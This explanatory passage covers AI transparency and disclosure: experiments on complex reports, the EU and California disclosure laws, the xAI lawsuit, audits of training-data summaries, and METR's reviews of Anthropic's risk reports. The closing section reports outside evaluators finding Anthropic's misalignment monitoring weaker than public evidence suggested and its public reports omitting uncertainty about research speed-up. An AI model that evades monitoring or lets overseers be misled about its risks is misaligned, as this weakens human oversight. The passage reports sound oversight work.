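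Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company needed all those pages. Jin, Luca and Martin (2022), in the published version of *Complex Disclosure*, therefore studied deliberate complexity in a laboratory game much like their earlier one about silence. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could choose how complex to make the report, from the number itself to a list of 20 numbers that added up to it. A short list for a secret 3 might be 7, −6 and 2. Senders again wanted receivers to guess high, while receivers wanted to guess accurately.

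Senders made their reports complex more than half the time, which was profitable because receivers made systematic mistakes with complex reports. In the 2018 version by Jin and colleagues, senders came to use short lists for numbers of 8 or more and lists of at least 15 items for numbers of 3 or less. For numbers in between, they used the long lists about a third of the time. Receivers guessed too high on both low and middling numbers.

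In the main sessions, receivers learned the true number after every round. Such feedback eventually leads to nearly full disclosure in games where senders can stay silent, but in this game complex disclosures continued to mislead receivers.

One explanation is that receivers are overconfident in their arithmetic. Suppose a receiver adds up a long list and gets 6. She knows that senders mostly use long lists to hide low numbers, so she would guess lower, perhaps 4, if she doubted her answer, but she guesses 6 if she trusts it. Jin and colleagues asked receivers about their beliefs, and most of the evidence supported this explanation. Receivers understood why senders used long lists but overestimated their own ability to add them up. The researchers also calculated that naivety about senders' motives could have produced similar guesses.

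An AI developer that has to publish its safety results could do something similar by spreading the bad results over 40 tables without giving a total. A reader who suspects this may still be too confident of having found the important bad results. However, senders in the game had no honest reason to use a long list, since a single number contained everything the receiver needed. A developer that reports tests for many languages and groups of users does need many tables, so length alone is weak evidence that it is hiding something.

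### Short versions and timely warnings

One remedy is a *layered notice*, which starts with a short summary and leads to more detail for readers who want it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe evaluations of impact assessment cards, which set out an AI system's purpose, risks and benefits in a compact format. Readers found information faster with the cards than with narrative reports, and did better on tasks that used that information. This is indirect evidence for starting with a short summary, but it doesn't show whether readers would go on to the detail. If few do, whoever writes the summary decides what most people learn. A bank could report its system's accuracy there and leave its wrongful refusals for the detailed section.

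Another remedy is to hide the detail until somebody asks for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this for model formulas but did not test it. Kizilcec proposes offering explanations to people whose results surprise them, because trust differed between the messages mainly among disappointed learners. A bank, for example, could send a fuller explanation to applicants it refuses than to those it accepts. Waiting for people to ask works only if they know what to ask, and most responses in AISI's study did not include a direct question about whether the other party was an AI.

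The warning in the fourth apartment experiment has better experimental support than either of these remedies, and people did not have to ask for it. It added only a sentence or two, when people needed it. A bank's system could similarly alert a loan officer to an application unlike those in its training data. However, the researchers already knew which apartments were odd, and a bank would need software to detect unusual applications. If that software raised too many false alarms, loan officers would probably learn to ignore them.

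### Letting experts read it

Most people will never read a system card, but they can read what somebody like Mowshowitz writes about it. A few experts can inform a large audience this way, provided the experts have a reason to read the cards.

Investors may ignore a complicated disclosure even when they could understand it. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which players do better when their choices match other people's, much as an investor's profit depends on what other investors will pay. Qu and colleagues proved that, in some situations, an expert who expects everyone else to ignore a complicated disclosure can rationally ignore it too, because knowing its contents won't help her predict what the others will do. In their laboratory experiments, rewards for matching others made capable players less likely to analyse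 disclosures, especially if they thought that others were unlikely to understand them. The University of South Florida's *Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (2026) suggests that simpler disclosures could prevent this inattention from spreading through a market.

The result applies more to people who buy shares in an AI company than to auditors, who are paid to find problems whatever other people think. But auditors can be overwhelmed too. Jin and colleagues note that financial experts have partly blamed the 2008 crisis on the complexity of financial products, although the issuers had supposedly disclosed the risks to a rating agency. Having experts read disclosures therefore helps more when ordinary users lack time than when a document is too complicated for anyone to understand.

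### Letting an AI read it

A chatbot can summarise a 186-page report much faster than a person can read it, but in October 2025 researchers withdrew a paper that had seemed to be good evidence that such summaries help. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures were much shorter than the originals and explained the stock market's reactions better. It also reported that "bloated" disclosures were associated with less efficient share prices. One of the co-authors later tried to replicate key results, and the new analyses did not support them. The paper is no longer a reason to think AI summaries help investors, though its withdrawal doesn't show that they are useless.

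A reader who asked a chatbot about the subject might not learn that research on it had been discredited. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) examined how ChatGPT handles such research in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* According to The Scientist's report on the study, *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, ChatGPT failed to flag retracted and problematic articles. Thelwall told the magazine that researchers could repeat the study with more powerful models, and newer ones may well do better, particularly if they search the web before answering.

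Small error rates also add up. If a summary makes 50 statements and each has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 64%, assuming independent errors. Readers can catch some of these errors by asking which page supports each important statement and checking it. Omissions are harder to catch, because the reader would have to know what else was in the document. It probably helps to ask specific questions, such as which figures the developer has corrected since the last version, instead of asking for a general summary. A reader who uses a developer's own chatbot to summarise that developer's risk report has to trust the company for both the report and the summary.

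### An excuse for saying less?

A developer that doesn't want to publish its test results could cite most of this research and argue, perhaps correctly, that its customers are happier with a short statement. Saxon and colleagues warn that if disclosure does reduce trust, companies will have another reason to avoid it.

But information that overwhelms a customer may be what an auditor needs. In the apartment experiments, lay people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its mistake on an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. The same formula had helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predict that mistake, because it showed that the model added $350,000 per bathroom. They point out that finding such a case would have been much harder with a hidden formula.

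A longer document can help even people who don't read it. A two-page version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report might well have left out the eleven-month gap in the company's filters. Most customers won't read the full report, but they benefit if someone who does tells them about the gap.

Mei and colleagues observe that different groups need different explanations, and a developer can publish more than one. The bank can send a refused applicant one page with the main reasons and the steps for contesting the decision, and give its auditor the complete test results. A developer worried only about overload can put a short version in front of the long one. If it withholds the long version from everyone, it needs another reason, such as privacy or security.

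## What does the law require, and do the requirements work?

European Union law requires banks to explain many automated decisions, such as refusing an applicant. Other laws specify what developers must publish about their training data, and a California law prohibits some misleading statements about AI risks.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires organisations to tell people how they use their personal data. Articles 13 and 14 list what an organisation must disclose when it obtains the data, and Article 15 lets people request information about their data later. If an organisation makes an important decision about somebody by automated means alone, that person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 12 requires the information to be concise, intelligible and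 in plain language.

The EU's Court of Justice clarified this duty in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, and the company argued that this was a trade secret.

The court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed with different data. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the refused loan applicant that an income of £44,000 would have been enough.

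The word "actually" means that an explanation has to be faithful as well as clear. Applicants can rarely check whether it is faithful, but the ruling gives a data protection authority or a court a chance to. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot automatically exempt trade secrets.

A bank might try to avoid the GDPR duty by having a loan officer make the final decision. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, closes much of this gap. Article 86 applies even when a person makes the decision, if the decision is significant and based on the output of certain *high-risk* systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Those affected can request a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

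A bank that bought its system can give such an explanation only if it understands the system. Article 13 therefore requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and how to interpret its output.

Under the AI Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring until as late as December 2027, so a lender has to check the current timetable as well as the Act.

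### Labels and training-data summaries

Article 50 of the AI Act covers situations in which people might not realise that AI is involved. Developers must design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a way that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Many people in AISI's study never asked whether they were talking to an AI, and a notice at the start of a conversation would help such people. Article 50 does not specifically require a chatbot to answer truthfully when somebody does ask.

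Two other laws require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI.

| | AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians, including those who substantially modify somebody else's system |
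| Required detail | A "sufficiently detailed summary" | A "high-level summary" covering at least 12 topics |
| Format | A six-page official template | No set format |
| Start date | August 2025 for new models and August 2027 for older ones | January 2026, for systems released since January 2022 |
| Enforcement | The EU's AI Office, since August 2026 | Probably California's Unfair Competition Law |

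The 12 topics in AB 2013 include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defence.

The EU template is more specific than California's requirements, under which a developer might mention only "publicly available" web pages. For example, most providers in the EU have to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. A newspaper could look for its website on that list.

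### A ban on misleading statements about catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of *frontier models*, which the law defines by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. These developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety frameworks and may not mislead people about whether they follow them. These larger developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

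The ban has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This is more lenient than the FTC's test for deception, which doesn't depend on intent. Suppose a developer announces that its filters block requests for help with weapons, and later discovers that they had not worked for months. The exception would probably apply if the developer had tested the filters properly before the announcement, but if it had never tested them, it would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable.

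This exception is useful because developers who feared a penalty for every mistake would probably publish less about risk. But it also makes violations harder to prove, since most of the evidence of what a company knew is inside the company.

Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 has no such provision, and its absence became one of the main issues when a developer challenged the law in court.

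### What companies filed in California

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted training-data summaries under AB 2013. OpenAI's is short and touches on all 12 topics, while Anthropic's addresses each in turn and explains more. According to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names a specific dataset. Both describe broad categories, such as public information, data from business partners, data from users and synthetic (software-generated) data.

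Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini. In it, Google acknowledges that some of its datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information, and that they "may include or reference" copyrighted material.

OpenAI similarly disclosed that its data "may be protected by copyright". "May" is an odd word for a company to use about its own data, but a plain yes would tell readers little more. As Shen and colleagues note, copyright applies to a work as soon as someone creates it, so any model trained on a large part of the web has almost certainly used copyrighted material. Disclosing whether the data includes such material therefore does little to help anyone choose between these models.

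Anthropic's filing is somewhat more useful. In it, the company explains that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, and uses privacy tools to obscure sensitive data. OpenAI did not explain how it collects public data. But a novelist still can't learn from Anthropic's filing whether the company used her book.

The law became vaguer before it passed. According to Shen and colleagues, after industry objected, legislators changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a range. The final text doesn't define how much detail a high-level summary needs.

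### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a limited disclosure the next day. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak, and the Fifth by taking its trade secrets without compensation. It also called the law too vague to follow.

A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block enforcement while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the order in detail. The judge found xAI's trade secret argument too abstract because the company had not shown that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. On xAI's claim that the law was vague, he observed that the company used "dataset", a word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

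The free-speech claim was stronger. American courts apply different tests to laws that compel speech:

- **Strict scrutiny** requires a compelling government interest and a law closely fitted to it. xAI wants this test, which few laws survive.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** often applies to commercial speech. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.
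- **A more lenient test**, named after the *Zauderer* case, applies to some purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

The judge chose the intermediate test. According to an excerpt from the order published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, he rejected the lenient test because courts have mostly used it for rules against misleading advertising, and AB 2013 is not such a rule. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. But he left open whether the law demands more than necessary. He said xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, which was not enough to block the law.

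xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in effect, and the original court has paused its own proceedings. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

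Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably damage them less. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, does not side with xAI. In a brief summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens, and that courts should review them leniently.

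The other companies' filings help California defend the law. Sokhansanj argues that if the state accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that complying would reveal a valuable secret. But summaries too general to help competitors may not help customers either. If California required more detail to make them useful, it would strengthen xAI's case.

### Grading five European summaries

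The EU's more detailed rule had a slower start. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for the training content summaries required by Article 53(1)(d) in January 2026, almost six months after the duty began. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements.

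The researchers found four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They also included a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template, though Microsoft did not present it as the required summary.

To grade the documents, they broke the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gave its name and, separately, its contact details. A document earned 1 point for each sufficient answer, half a point for each partly sufficient one and none otherwise. More important questions carried more weight. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness counted towards a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension counted towards a usefulness score.

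| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Most of the problems in the first four were easy to fix. Hugging Face had put some information about synthetic data in the wrong field, and SpeakLeash referred readers to other documents for its list of public data sources. The Phi-4 document was much worse. Its answer to the question of whether Microsoft had used public data was that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information, and the parts on the sources and uses of personal data were missing.

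The overall scores are less reliable than they look. Blankvoort and colleagues say they averaged the scores for the template's sections, but averaging the published section scores gives different totals. SmolLM3 would score about 70% for usefulness and Bielik about 83%, which reverses their order. Apertus comes first and Phi-4 last either way.

A good grade also doesn't prove that a summary is true or that the provider obeyed the law. The researchers graded the documents' contents without inspecting the training data. They counted optional questions as mandatory, so a provider could comply fully and still lose points. Bria scored well partly because it reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail.

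The audit does show that small developers can complete the form well. A Polish volunteer project completed most of it, which makes it harder for the largest companies to argue that the template is impractical. However, the AI Office could not take enforcement action until 2 August 2026, so the audit covers a period when companies risked no fine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the companies with no European summary, had already filed the vaguer one in California.

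### Why the required information may not help

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between what data-transparency laws promise and what they achieve. One is the *specification gap* between a law's purpose and the information it requires. For example, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include personal information, which might help someone who wants to avoid every product trained on such data. But people who want to know whether a developer used their own data need membership access, a way to check whether a dataset includes specific data. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it.

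Legislators could close this gap by requiring such access, but that would much strengthen objections about privacy and trade secrets. They could also give up some of their aims. Shen and colleagues recommend choosing a clear goal for each disclosure. They accept that disclosure is the wrong tool for some goals.

The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do. Advocates of AI transparency often cite American nutrition labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues point out that enforcement of these labels has had serious problems. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, the labels on 48% of products were wrong about vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped checking them by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained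 only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

Consumers cannot sue over food labels under federal law, though competitors can. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink, saying that its advertising of pomegranate juice was misleading. At the time, the FTC was investigating POM's own claims that pomegranate juice prevents disease. A competitor has a commercial reason to expose a rival's false claims, but may make false claims itself.

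This evidence is old and concerns errors on labels, not whether accurate labels improve people's diets. It is still a warning for AI, because measuring the vitamins in a box of cereal is far easier than checking a description of a training dataset. The FDA also employs many scientists, while few agencies have many AI experts.

AB 2013 has no enforcement provision. California's attorney general would probably use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Breaches of Article 50 of the AI Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% would be $300 million, which equals the maximum Californian penalty for 120,000 violations. The difference in practice would depend on how a court counted violations. Popular AI reports that California's justice department has requested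 money to monitor compliance, so the state may be taking enforcement more seriously than the law's text suggests.

Low penalties matter because full disclosure can be expensive. Suppose naming a collection of pirated books would create a 5% chance of a $10 million copyright judgment. The expected cost is $500,000, far more than a single $2,500 penalty for omitting the collection, so a company that cared only about cost would omit it.

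Private lawsuits can sometimes uncover what a public summary omits. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports on a copyright case in which Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. The judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". But the plaintiffs in such a case already have a lawyer and a reason to suspect the company. Private plaintiffs can sue under AB 2013 itself only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they cannot collect the civil penalties.

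The *impact gap* remains even if a disclosure is accurate and specific. To influence developers, readers have to understand the disclosure, have a better product to switch to, and switch in large enough numbers. If every good chatbot was trained on copyrighted books, a reader who objects can only stop using chatbots.

Companies can also respond in ways legislators did not intend. After American law added sesame to the allergens that food labels must declare, more products listed it, since a company is less likely to face a penalty for declaring sesame unnecessarily than for failing to declare it. People with a sesame allergy then had fewer products to choose from. An AI developer can similarly state that its data "may include" every sensitive category. This protects the developer, but nobody can use the statement to find a system that avoids such data.

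### The dispute over mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails, and would usually fail even if officials enforced it well. They point out that people face far more disclosures than they could ever read, about loans, medical treatments, websites and much else, even though each may seem reasonable by itself. Most people also lack the background to use the information, and many do not want to make the decision it is supposed to improve. Legislators keep passing disclosure laws because they are cheap and hardly anybody opposes informing the public.

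Simplifying the forms does not fully answer this argument, because a shorter form still competes with all the others for people's attention. Federal home loans, one of Shen and colleagues' examples, involve 50 different disclosures, so a borrower could understand any one of them and still be overwhelmed by the number of forms.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They studied 18 policies and concluded that many were ineffective or even counterproductive, but that disclosure can work when it fits into decisions people already make. Buyers have to receive the information when they are choosing, in a form they can use quickly. Sellers then have to notice that buyers are choosing differently and improve their products in response.

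Restaurant hygiene grades seemed to be the best example of effective disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. A diner sees the card at the door, understands an A or a C immediately, and can eat somewhere else. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

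In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) checked the health result using more hospital data and separate reports of illness. They found that southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway when the outbreak ended. They also found the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, so the cards probably did not cause it.

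The new analysis removes the strongest evidence that a simple, well-placed disclosure achieved its ultimate purpose. The grades may still have improved health slightly, since a small improvement would be hard to detect in hospital records. The analysis also does not overturn the finding that customers paid attention to the grades. Ho, also one of Shen's co-authors, had earlier warned that grading can take inspectors' time away from more serious hazards.

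This favours Ben-Shahar and Schneider, particularly for laws like AB 2013. An AI training-data summary is harder to understand than a letter grade, users seldom see it when choosing a chatbot, and no inspector has checked it. If restaurant grades did not clearly make people healthier, there is little reason to expect such a summary to change the market through consumers' choices.

Their argument is weaker against the right to an explanation that the Court of Justice upheld in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A refused customer asks for an explanation of one decision and can use it to correct an error or contest the result. This is much closer to the conditions that Fung, Graham and Weil describe, though it does not guarantee that many people will use the right.

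Training-data summaries can also be useful even if they don't persuade consumers. Shen and colleagues recommend designing them for journalists, researchers and non-profit groups. These readers need standard forms, preferably on one website, to compare companies, which is a good reason to prefer the EU's template to California's free-form summaries. They also need details specific enough to investigate. Popular AI suggests that an illustrator could use a summary to find where and when a company collected a dataset, then check whether her drawings were online there at the time.

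## How can a disclosure be judged?

Most criteria for a good disclosure can be tested. An illustrator, for example, can test a training-data summary by comparing it with the dates of her own drawings. The usual difficulty is that the people who rely on a disclosure seldom have the evidence to check it.

| Criterion | Test | Evidence needed | Who can gather it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human disclosure: accurate | Do the statements match the data, system and results they describe? | The data, the model and the test records | Auditors and regulators with access; anyone, if the developer has released them |
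| Human disclosure: complete for its purpose | Does it answer the questions its readers need answered? | A list of those questions | Anyone who knows what the readers have to decide |
| Human disclosure: current | Does it describe the version now in use? | Dates, version numbers and a log of changes | The developer; outsiders, if the log is public |
| Human disclosure: checkable | Could somebody else repeat the test or count? | Methods, code and test questions | Any outsider with the skill to try |
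| System disclosure: faithful | Does the decision depend on the stated reason, and on nothing important that the reason omits? | The system's decisions on altered inputs | The developer, or anyone who can run the system many times |
| System disclosure: useful for prediction | Do people predict the system's decisions better with the explanation than without it? | Predictions from both groups, and the real decisions | Researchers and auditors |
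| Deception | What would a reasonable recipient believe, and is it true? | A survey of recipients, and the facts | Anyone can run the survey; the facts may need an auditor |
| Information overload | Do recipients answer questions or decide better with the information than without it? | A randomised comparison | The discloser, or researchers with willing participants |

No document contains everything about a system, so whether a disclosure is complete depends on its purpose. The audit of European training-data summaries based its checks on an official template, but a letter to a refused applicant only has to cover what the applicant needs to understand and contest the decision. For both tests of system disclosure, researchers already run similar tests on language models, using planted hints for one and predictions about similar cases for the other.

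Averaging the results into one score would be a mistake, because a false datasheet would get credit for being up to date and easy to check.

### Four disclosures from one bank

Suppose the bank scores applicants as before. Each starts with 20 points and gains one for each £1,000 of income and three for each year of credit history, and the pass mark is 60. But the bank's system now also subtracts ten points for living in certain postcodes. An applicant from one of those postcodes earns £35,000 and has four years of credit history and no missed payments. The applicant scores 57, so the bank refuses the loan.

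The bank has published an extract from its datasheet: "The training data are 50,000 loans that we made between 2015 and 2019. We recorded each borrower's income, credit history and missed payments, and whether they repaid." The applicant has no way to check the extract, but an auditor opens the files and finds 50,000 loans, so the count is accurate. The files also contain postcodes, which the extract does not mention, so it is incomplete for anyone looking for bias. The extract is also out of date, because the bank has since retrained the system on newer loans.

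The system's rationale is "Your credit history is too short." With five years of history the applicant would have scored 60 and received the loan, so the stated reason did affect the decision. But the applicant would have scored 67 without the postcode penalty, and the rationale omits this factor, which gives the applicant the best grounds for complaint. The rationale is also a poor guide to other decisions, since a reader would wrongly expect the system to refuse an otherwise identical applicant from another postcode.

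The bank also claims that its system is "right nine times out of ten". It tested the system on 1,000 past borrowers:

| | Repaid | Did not repay |
|---|---|---|
| System would approve | 860 | 60 |
| System would refuse | 40 | 40 |

The system was right about 900 of them, so the figure is accurate. But half of the 80 people it would have refused repaid their loans. To test whether the claim misleads, the bank could show it to a few hundred people and ask how many of every ten refused borrowers would have failed to repay. If most people answer nine, the claim has misled them, because the right answer is five.

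Finally, the bank encloses a list of hyperparameters with its refusal letters, under the heading "How our system works". To test the list, the bank could include it with a random half of the letters and ask every recipient the same questions, such as how to contest the decision. Suppose 70 out of 100 people answer correctly without the list and 55 out of 100 with it. If the list made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. With 20 people in each group, the same percentages would be weak evidence that the list made a difference. An engineer who had to rebuild the system might do better with the list, so the bank should test each kind of recipient separately.

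### Scoring descriptions automatically

Surveys like these take time and money, so Saxon and colleagues tried to automate part of the work with language models. They measured two qualities of a system description. *Replicability* is how fully the description gives the information needed to rebuild the system. *Style-appropriateness* is how well a member of the public could understand the writing.

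It is hard to measure directly how much of a system a paragraph describes. The researchers therefore used research papers, each of which has a full description and a short one, the abstract. They estimated how much of the paper a reader could recover from the abstract:

1. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to generate a full paper from its abstract.
2. They looked for three-word sequences that appeared in both the generated text and the real paper.
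3. They divided the information in the shared sequences by the information in all the real paper's sequences. Rare sequences count for more, because they are harder to guess.

In symbols, with *p(t)* as the probability of a sequence *t* in the papers used for training:

replicability = Σ log *p(t)* over the shared sequences ÷ Σ log *p(t)* over all sequences in the real paper

Suppose a very short paper has three sequences, with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Their base-ten logarithms are −1, −2 and −3, which sum to −6. If the generated text contains only the rarest sequence, it scores −3 ÷ −6, or 50%, although it recovered only one of the three. The researchers also tried a second measure, which finds the closest match in the abstract for each sentence of the paper and averages the similarities.

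For style-appropriateness, they compared two versions of GPT-2. The general version had learned from a wide range of online English, and the academic version had also been through 100,000 computer science papers. The score is a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable each version finds the description:

style-appropriateness = −Σ log [ *p*(word | academic version, earlier words) ÷ *p*(word | general version, earlier words) ]

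A higher score means the text is more typical of general English. If the general version gives a word a probability of 4% and the academic version gives it 1%, that word adds about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 4) to the score. The formula adds up these amounts without dividing by the number of words, so a long plain description scores higher than a short one in the same style.

The pilot used 55 abstracts that described systems for the general public, such as translation tools and news readers. Four doctoral students in language technology rated how well each abstract explained the system's task, how it worked, and its data. Style-appropriateness correlated with the task ratings at 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Replicability, measured by three-word sequences, correlated at 0.31 with the ratings for how the system worked and at 0.28 with those for data.

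These correlations are modest. Squaring the highest shows that style accounts for about 13% of the variation in the task ratings. But the students did not agree closely with each other either. Their ratings of how well an abstract explained the system's workings correlated at only 0.32 on average, so no automatic measure could have matched all of them.

The researchers also showed each abstract to ten online workers. When the students had rated an abstract as clear about a system's task, the workers felt that they better understood both the task and how the system worked, with a correlation of 0.40 for the latter. Abstracts that explained the workings more clearly did not increase the feeling of understanding how the system worked. Saxon and colleagues call the connection illusory, because a detailed account of translating French into Arabic reveals nothing about the network that does it.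 A bank's leaflet on why lenders assess risk could similarly leave applicants feeling that they understand their score.

A plainer style was also associated with a stronger sense of understanding, but not with better memory of the text. Asking recipients whether they understood a disclosure is therefore not enough. However, the result may not hold for people reading about a decision that affects them, because the workers spent an average of only 35 seconds on each survey and the abstracts were written for researchers.

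Neither measure tests whether a description is true, which is the larger problem. Replicability compares a short text with a long one by the same people, so a vendor that lied in both could score very well. The measure is better suited to detecting summaries that leave out too much of a longer document. Saxon and colleagues suggest it could also be used for terms of service and instruction manuals.

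### Checking evidence that the public cannot see

To find out whether a statement is true, somebody has to compare it with the evidence behind it. The evaluator METR did this several times in 2026 for Anthropic's risk reports.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had cited a staff survey, and METR found that it had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the report. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report.

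Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

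METR also had internal data and interviews with staff for its November reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public version of the August report left out Anthropic's uncertainty about whether AI had doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence matched Anthropic's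 best guess, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But a reasonable reader would have taken the question as settled, and only someone with the private version could see that Anthropic was still unsure.

Readers of METR's own findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) face a similar problem. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they cannot judge that evidence.

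Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That summary leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks, so even the findings of a careful outside check can be reported to the public as a broader claim.

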